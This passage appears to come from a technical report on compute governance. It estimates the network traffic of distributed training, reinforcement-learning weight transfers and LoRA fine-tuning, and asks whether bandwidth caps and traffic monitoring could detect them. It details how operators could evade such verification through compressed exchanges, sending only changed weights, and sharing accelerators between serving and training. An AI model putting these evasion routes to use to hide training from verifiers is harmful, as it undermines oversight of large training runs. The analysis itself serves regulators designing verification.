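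The total fell only a hundredfold, less than one would expect from 500 local steps. If the spikes are five-minute averages, as in most of the charts, each represents 45 to 60 GB, which is close to one exchange of 32-bit values, at 32 GB in each direction. The 100 GB would then be about two exchanges, or 1,000 local steps. The ordinary run may have been much shorter, which would explain why the total didn't fall further.

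Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt to get past the limit. They did not test fragments or compression, and they say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could manage with much less traffic. Covenant-72B's compression would shrink the 16 GB exchange to about 0.2 GB, below the hourly limit. The test shows the alert works against basic DiLoCo, but a verifier would need a tighter alert for the newer methods.

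### Do these methods defeat limits on interconnect?

Ramiah and colleagues call the usefulness of networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training now needs a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to. Ansari, who reports this general objection, adds that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Covenant-72B strengthens the objection because it is larger than the examples Ansari cites, which had up to 10 billion parameters.

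Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise judges that bandwidth caps on computing sites are likely to be ineffective, using efficiency estimates fitted to runs with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a verifier can set a cap inside an inspected data centre far below ordinary internet speeds. A hundredth of the bandwidth for Llama 3.1 405B is still 1.3 GB/s, about 10,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The objection is strong against a rule that treats only fast networks as suspicious, but much weaker against a cap close to what serving needs.

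Defenders of such limits can also point to cumulative volume. Fragments and overlap spread an exchange over time, but all its bytes still have to cross the network. Each replica in the Llama example would send 113 TB a day with either DiLoCo or Streaming DiLoCo at 16 bits, 28 TB with 4-bit values and 5 TB with SparseLoCo. A serving pod of the same size would send about 25 GB of bare text a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider an alert on volume much more reliable than one on momentary rates, partly because their monitor could miss a burst between readings.

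It might seem that larger models must stand out more, since each exchange grows with the number of parameters. But the computing between exchanges grows just as fast, so on the same pod a model ten times as large has exchanges ten times as big and ten times as rare. The number of parameters cancels out:

average rate sent = bytes sent per parameter × operations per second ÷ (6 × tokens processed between exchanges).

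Here the operations and tokens are those of one pod. Simulations by Douillard and colleagues gave a similar result. Streaming DiLoCo with all its features needed roughly 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep accelerators computing 95 per cent of the time, whether the model had 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s respectively. A larger model therefore makes single exchanges easier to spot but does not raise the average rate. Faster accelerators do raise it, because they reach the next exchange sooner.

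The margin depends mostly on how tight the cap is. At 1 Mb/s, a pod in the Llama example would take about 25 hours to send one SparseLoCo exchange, long enough to compute 14,000 training steps. The longest interval between exchanges in the 2023 tests was 2,000 steps, with a 150-million-parameter model and no compression. Later work on larger models has used shorter intervals, with 100 local steps for INTELLECT-1, 30 for Covenant-72B and 24 for Decoupled DiLoCo. Training at full speed under this cap would need a large advance on anything published.

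At 1 MB/s, the pod could send its data for one exchange in about three hours, the time it takes to run 1,800 steps. That interval is within the range tested on the small model. Receiving the other replicas' changes at that speed would take 16 days, so the cap would also have to apply to incoming data. Smaller pods leave a smaller margin above the limit. A participant in Covenant-72B sent an average of about 1.6 MB/s, or 5.6 GB per hour, which is less than three times the prototype's hourly limit.

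## What do reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and weight updates look like on the network?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers it has generated, so many of the accelerators in a run do the same work as a serving system. Developers use it mainly to improve skills such as programming and mathematics after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model. A fine-tuning method called LoRA can produce gradients about two hundred times smaller than those of full training.

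### One step of reinforcement learning

*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides a reinforcement learning run into three parts. Generators are accelerators that write answers to a set of problems. An environment scores each answer, for example by running generated code against tests. The trainer, a separate group of accelerators, computes gradients from the answers and scores, updates the parameters and sends the new ones to the generators.

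Generators usually write 8 or 16 answers to each problem, and the trainer reinforces those that score above the group's average. The article covers four experiments with programming tasks:

| Model | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Share of GPUs generating | Time the trainer waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 64 | 192 | 75% | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 50% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 32, later 48 | 24 | 43%, later 33% | 30 to 60% |
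| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version, other software | 32 | 64 | 67% | 60% |

The trainer waits because a few long answers hold up each group and many answers are useless for training. In the GLM-5 run, the model solved 55 per cent of the problems on every attempt, so those problems gave the trainer nothing to reinforce. In the first run, the software discarded 60 per cent of the answers it had started. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that generation took over 70 per cent of the time when generation and training took turns.

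The first run also allows a rough estimate of the traffic. Each step used 512 answers, and the generators delivered 1.95 per second, so a step took about 4.4 minutes. The model takes up 470 GB at 16 bits per weight. The table assumes the trainer shards everything, keeps each set of experts within a node and processes each step in one piece.

| Traffic between nodes | Direction | Estimated size per step |
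|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients in the trainer | both ways between trainer nodes | 150 GB per GPU, about 10 TB in total |
| New weights | trainer to generators | 470 GB for each of 24 replicas, about 11 TB in total |
| Answers as bare tokens | generators to trainer | at most 67 MB |

Each generator replica fit in one node, so generation caused almost no traffic between nodes. In the GLM-5 run, by contrast, each replica had 32 prefill and 32 decode GPUs, which would have produced the all-to-all traffic and KV cache transfers of a large model-serving system.

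The trainer therefore has the same two-way traffic as ordinary training, but with a longer cycle and long pauses. The weight transfer can match that traffic in total volume, but it runs only one way, from the trainer to the generators. Sending the weights at 8 bits, the precision the generators used, would halve the volume of the transfer.

The flow of answers back to the trainer can be large. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny numerical differences can send the same token to different experts in the trainer and the generator, which disturbs learning. Some systems therefore record the generator's choices and repeat them in the trainer. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, with eight choices in each of 58 layers, that adds 464 numbers per token, which at one byte each take up 116 times as much space as the token itself. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports up to tens of gigabits per second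 of such data. The company trains GLM-5 with steps of less than five minutes. Sending one 1.6 TB copy of the weights to the generator every five minutes averages 43 Gb/s, so traffic in the two directions can be similar in volume.

### How long a weight transfer takes

Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes a transfer of 1.6 TB from 64 trainer GPUs to 32 generator GPUs. If the load is even, each trainer GPU sends 25 GB and each generator GPU receives 50 GB. Receiving 50 GB over a 400 Gb/s link takes at least one second.

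The usual method, which gathered each layer on one trainer GPU and broadcast it from there, took 86.1 seconds. When the generators instead read the data directly from all the trainer GPUs, the update took 9.3 seconds. Stopping the generators took much of the remaining time. They used expert parallelism, so no GPU could pause alone without leaving the others stuck in an all-to-all, and the software checked for agreement to pause only once every 32 passes. With a check at every pass, the whole update took 3.9 seconds.

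Others have reported similar improvements. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) covers the one-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes direct transfers from 256 trainer GPUs to 128 generator GPUs. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models from 16 billion to one trillion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Older method | Newer method | Source |
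|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 800 billion | 86.1 s | 3.9 s | Prime Intellect |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 53 s | 7.2 s | LMSYS |
| Models up to the size of Kimi K2 | 235 billion to 1 trillion | tens to hundreds of seconds for the largest | 1.3 s | *fabric-lib* |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5 billion | 3.57 s | 0.18 s | Jiang, Hsia and colleagues |

The times are not strictly comparable because the hardware and replica counts differ, but they show that the transfer can be a short burst at close to full link speed. For GLM-5.2, each network card reached about 45 of its 50 GB/s.

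At one update every five minutes, a 3.9-second transfer occupies 1.3 per cent of the time. A generator GPU that receives 50 GB per update averages 0.17 GB/s. The real volume was about 2.2 times the ideal one, which raises the average to 0.37 GB/s. This is still a small fraction of the all-to-all traffic in a large expert-parallel group. The transfer could be easy to miss in a counter that reports only each card's total, but flow records would separate it by sender.

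### Older weights and shared accelerators

If generators wait for new weights before they start the next answers, an observer would see the trainer's exchanges stop while the generators work, and the generators' traffic stop while the trainer works. There would be no reason for independent services to alternate like this.

Asynchronous systems avoid the waiting, so most of this pattern disappears. The generators keep producing answers while the trainer computes, so some answers come from older weights. Answers from weights that are too old can harm learning, so developers limit how old the weights can be. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 steps in two of their runs. Prime Intellect's software installs new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an answer, so a single answer may come from more than one version of the model.

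Even these systems can leave a trace at each update. In the GLM-5.2 test, the generators paused, received the weights and resumed. The software described in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) also clears the generators' KV caches at every update to avoid mixing entries from different versions of the weights. The generators would then have to reprocess the text of unfinished answers, which should cause a burst of prefill traffic.

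A cluster can also alternate the same accelerators between generation and training. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the weights then usually stay within a node, so an observer would find no large one-way transfer. The gradient exchange remains if the trainer spans several nodes. *KnitTrans* (2026) reports that such a shared system trained on answers that were about one step fresher on average than those in a system with separate groups of accelerators, under the same settings. Developers therefore have a reason other than concealment to choose the layout that hides the weight transfer.

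### Sending only what has changed

Most of the weights a generator receives are identical to those it already has. Trainers usually keep a 32-bit copy of each parameter but send a version rounded to BF16, a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If each step moves a parameter by 0.000001 in the same direction, the changes add up in the 32-bit copy, but the rounded value changes only about once in 120 steps.

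Hu and colleagues measured this effect on a 30-billion-parameter model with five kinds of reinforcement learning. Over 99.4 per cent of the 32-bit values changed at each update, but only 0.6 to 0.7 per cent of the BF16 values did. Sending only the changed values and their positions, with compression, reduced the transfer 60- to 101-fold for models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The generators still had exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a similar reduction of about 79-fold.

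Such small updates can travel over ordinary connections. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a full transfer of an 8-billion-parameter model took 17.3 seconds at 10 Gb/s, while sending only the changes took 0.25 seconds. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for Cursor's programming model, which has about one trillion parameters. At every training step, the trainer uploaded a few gigabytes of changes to cloud storage. Generators in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes from that storage and had no direct connection to the trainer.

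An inspector at one of those generator sites would find a group of accelerators that produces text and regularly downloads a few gigabytes. An ordinary expert-parallel service can move more parameter data than that. By the earlier estimate, a DeepSeek GPU that replaces one expert per layer receives 2.6 GB, perhaps every ten minutes. That data comes from within the serving group or its stored copies, whereas Composer 2's updates carry parameter values that did not exist before the latest training step.

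### How is this different from loading a model to serve it?

Loading a model for serving is also a one-way transfer of all its parameters, and a new version has to reach every replica. The obvious difference is how often the transfer happens. A reinforcement learning run with five-minute steps updates its generators 288 times a day, while a service needs to reload a replica only when the operator releases a new version or something fails.

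Some services start replicas often, though. Gao and colleagues examined a 24-hour trace of requests to Microsoft's language models. The busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load, and in one five-minute window the busiest second had 4.22 times the window's average. An operator who starts and stops replicas to follow demand could load the same model many times a day. An operator who runs replicas on cheap machines that the cloud provider can reclaim at short notice would have to load it even more often.

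Starting a replica takes tens of seconds, so operators cannot add one for every short peak, and many keep spare capacity instead. When Gao and colleagues replayed a production trace on eight GPUs, the GPUs used on average 18.9 per cent of their computing capacity. Model loading in a normal service should therefore follow changes in demand over minutes or hours, not a fixed training step.

Checking whether the receiving accelerators already hold the model is more informative. A serving replica loads its weights and then works for hours. A generator is already working when it receives new weights, and continues the same job afterwards. A verifier who can see both the transfer and the traffic inside the replica could look for work immediately before and after the transfer. Several repetitions of this pattern within an hour would be strong evidence of reinforcement learning, since ordinary serving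 rarely needs to replace most of a busy replica's weights.

Some designs make the sequence harder to find. In *RLBoost* (2025), each generator fetches the latest weights when the cloud provider allocates a machine to it, so its first transfer looks just like a serving replica starting up. Only later updates distinguish the two. *Laminar* (2025) stores new weights in the main memory of the generators' machines, and each generator collects them when it is ready. The last part of the transfer stays inside the machine, although the weights still reach that machine over the network.

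The sender is not a reliable clue either. Serving replicas normally load weights from storage, but Composer 2's generators did too. Conversely, *When Shards Fly* (2026) mentions serving systems that copy a model from replica to replica in a chain, so storage does not have to supply every copy.

Reinforcement learning can create a two-way exchange between generators. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues have the trainer send each part of the model only once and let the generators pass parts on to each other. With two generator replicas, each could receive half of the model from the trainer and send a copy of that half to the other. Earlier in this report, regular two-way exchanges of parameter-sized data between replicas seemed the best evidence that the replicas were training. Here, neither replica computes gradients, but the trainer does, so a verifier who reported training would still be right about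 the job as a whole.

Repeated large transfers of weights are therefore a good sign of reinforcement learning when the verifier can see individual replicas. Their absence is weaker evidence against it, because an operator can send only the changes to the weights, update less often or use the same accelerators for training and inference.

### Would a bandwidth cap stop it?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning and LoRA to future work, but warn that interconnect limits may not work against either. The published systems suggest where these limits might fail.

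A cap on traffic between pods would not limit reinforcement learning if the trainer and generators fitted in one pod. Prime Intellect's GLM-5.2 test used 96 GPUs, fewer than the 128 that Scher and Thiergart suggest for a pod. It shows that a pod of that size can run the whole reinforcement learning cycle for a model with 800 billion parameters. The test covered only 20 updates and aimed to measure transfer times, so it does not show how much such a system could improve a model.

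If the trainer and generators are in different pods, sending 1.6 TB out of the trainer's pod under a 1 Mb/s cap would take 148 days. A 5 GB set of changes, roughly the size reported for Composer 2, would take 11 hours. That is about 130 five-minute steps, far more than the 16 that Chen and colleagues allowed.

At 1 MB/s, the same 5 GB would take 83 minutes, or about 17 steps. This is close to their limit, but the changes from 17 steps would take up more space than those from one. Hu and colleagues found that after ten steps, about a quarter of the values changed in a typical step had not changed before, so the list of changed values keeps growing. A cap of 1 MB/s would still slow the process considerably, though much less than it slows pretraining.

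A rule that allows full-speed transfers into a pod but caps outbound transfers would still restrict the trainer, but not generators that receive weights from a trainer outside the inspected site. The *INTELLECT 2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model with generators around the world, run by volunteers who did not need the developers' approval. The generators only had to receive weights and send back answers, which a cap designed for serving would permit.

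### Fine-tuning with few parameters

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the addition is the product of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix. The original has 16.8 million parameters, and the two small matrices together have 131,072. The developer chooses the rank, which is 16 in this example. A higher rank allows more complex changes but needs more parameters.

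LoRA trains about 42 million parameters when applied at rank 16 to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares this with training all 8 billion. The memory figures exclude activations and assume the same number of bytes per trained parameter as the earlier sharding example.

| | All parameters | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient per step at 16 bits | 16 GB | 84 MB |
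| Sent per GPU in a ring of eight | 28 GB | 147 MB |
| Time to send one gradient at 1 MB/s | 4.5 hours | 84 seconds |
| Time to send one gradient at 1 Mb/s | 36 hours | 11 minutes |
| Memory for parameters, gradients and optimizer | 128 GB | 17 GB |

The LoRA gradient is smaller than a single KV cache from the same model, which is about 1.1 GB for an 8,192-token prompt, but exchanging the gradient between pods every second would still exceed either cap. Replicas could instead train separately and exchange their changes roughly every ten minutes, as in the DiLoCo example for Llama 3.1 405B. That would need about 0.14 MB/s, slightly more than the 0.125 MB/s that a 1 Mb/s cap allows. Whether the model would learn as well is an open question, but the bandwidth cap alone would do little to prevent this kind of training.

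Many LoRA jobs can run on a single node. The 17 GB fit on one 80 GB GPU with room for activations, and eight GPUs in a node can exchange gradients over their internal links. An observer watching traffic between nodes would see the model and the training data arrive and perhaps a small file leave. Full fine-tuning of the same model also fits in one node if its eight GPUs share the 128 GB, so the absence of gradient traffic between nodes is not specific to LoRA.

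Such jobs are tiny compared with the training runs covered by rules on large-scale training. LoRA needs about four operations per parameter for each token instead of six, because the software does not compute gradients for the original matrices. At 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, one node could process about 8.6 billion tokens a day, using 2.8 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, it would take almost a century to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

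Training a small number of parameters can noticeably change a large model. LMSYS (2026) describes 12 hours of reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 43.3 to 76.7 per cent, equivalent to going from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. One 30-problem exam is weak evidence of the model's general ability, but a rule that aims to stop models from becoming more capable would still have to cover such runs.

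The Kimi K3 run also combined the features that are hardest to observe. The trainer and generators used the same GPUs, and only the LoRA parameters changed. A generator on another machine would have needed to receive only those parameters, not the whole model.

### What should "training" mean in a mixed cluster?

Some companies now use the same accelerators to generate text for training and for users. In the system described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, one group of accelerators serves customers, runs evaluations and generates answers for reinforcement learning. A separate group trains the model and sends new weights to the first group.

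Gao and colleagues go further and run both kinds of generation on the same GPU, keeping a customer-facing model and a model in training in memory together. Customers' requests have priority, and the training job uses the spare capacity. In tests with 16 to 64 serving GPUs, reinforcement learning ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as it did on systems with a fixed set of GPUs, and the service still met its promised response times. A verifier can't label such a GPU as only training or only serving, because the GPU may do both within the same second.

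A narrow definition of training would count only the accelerators that compute gradients, which are the easiest to recognise from traffic, at least when they span several nodes. But in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, it would cover only 64 of the 256 GPUs. An operator could declare the other 192 as serving, although they exist only to supply the trainer.

A broader definition would include all the computing that a training run depends on. For a limit expressed in operations, this makes less difference than you would expect from the number of GPUs. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the trainer uses every token, counting generation raises the total by a third. If the software discards 60 per cent of the answers, and these are as long as the rest, the increase is about 83 per cent. Generation occupies so many GPUs partly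 because decoding uses their arithmetic units inefficiently.

Neither definition is easy to check. According to Ansari, ways to avoid compute thresholds without regulators being able to detect it independently include fine-tuning and distributing training across reporting boundaries. The broader definition also depends on what happens to the answers later. If a company trains on its chatbot's conversations months afterwards, the traffic from those conversations would still have been ordinary serving traffic.

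A verifier could instead check whether a declared service's parameters change between declared releases. This would cover reinforcement learning on shared accelerators without requiring a label for each GPU. Limiting the volume of incoming data would not be enough, because a trillion-parameter model receiving 288 updates of 5 GB a day would take in 1.4 TB, less than the 2 TB needed to load it once at 16 bits. Comparing fingerprints of the parameters at random times would be a more direct test, but it requires access to the accelerators' memory or the stored model, which flow records do not provide.
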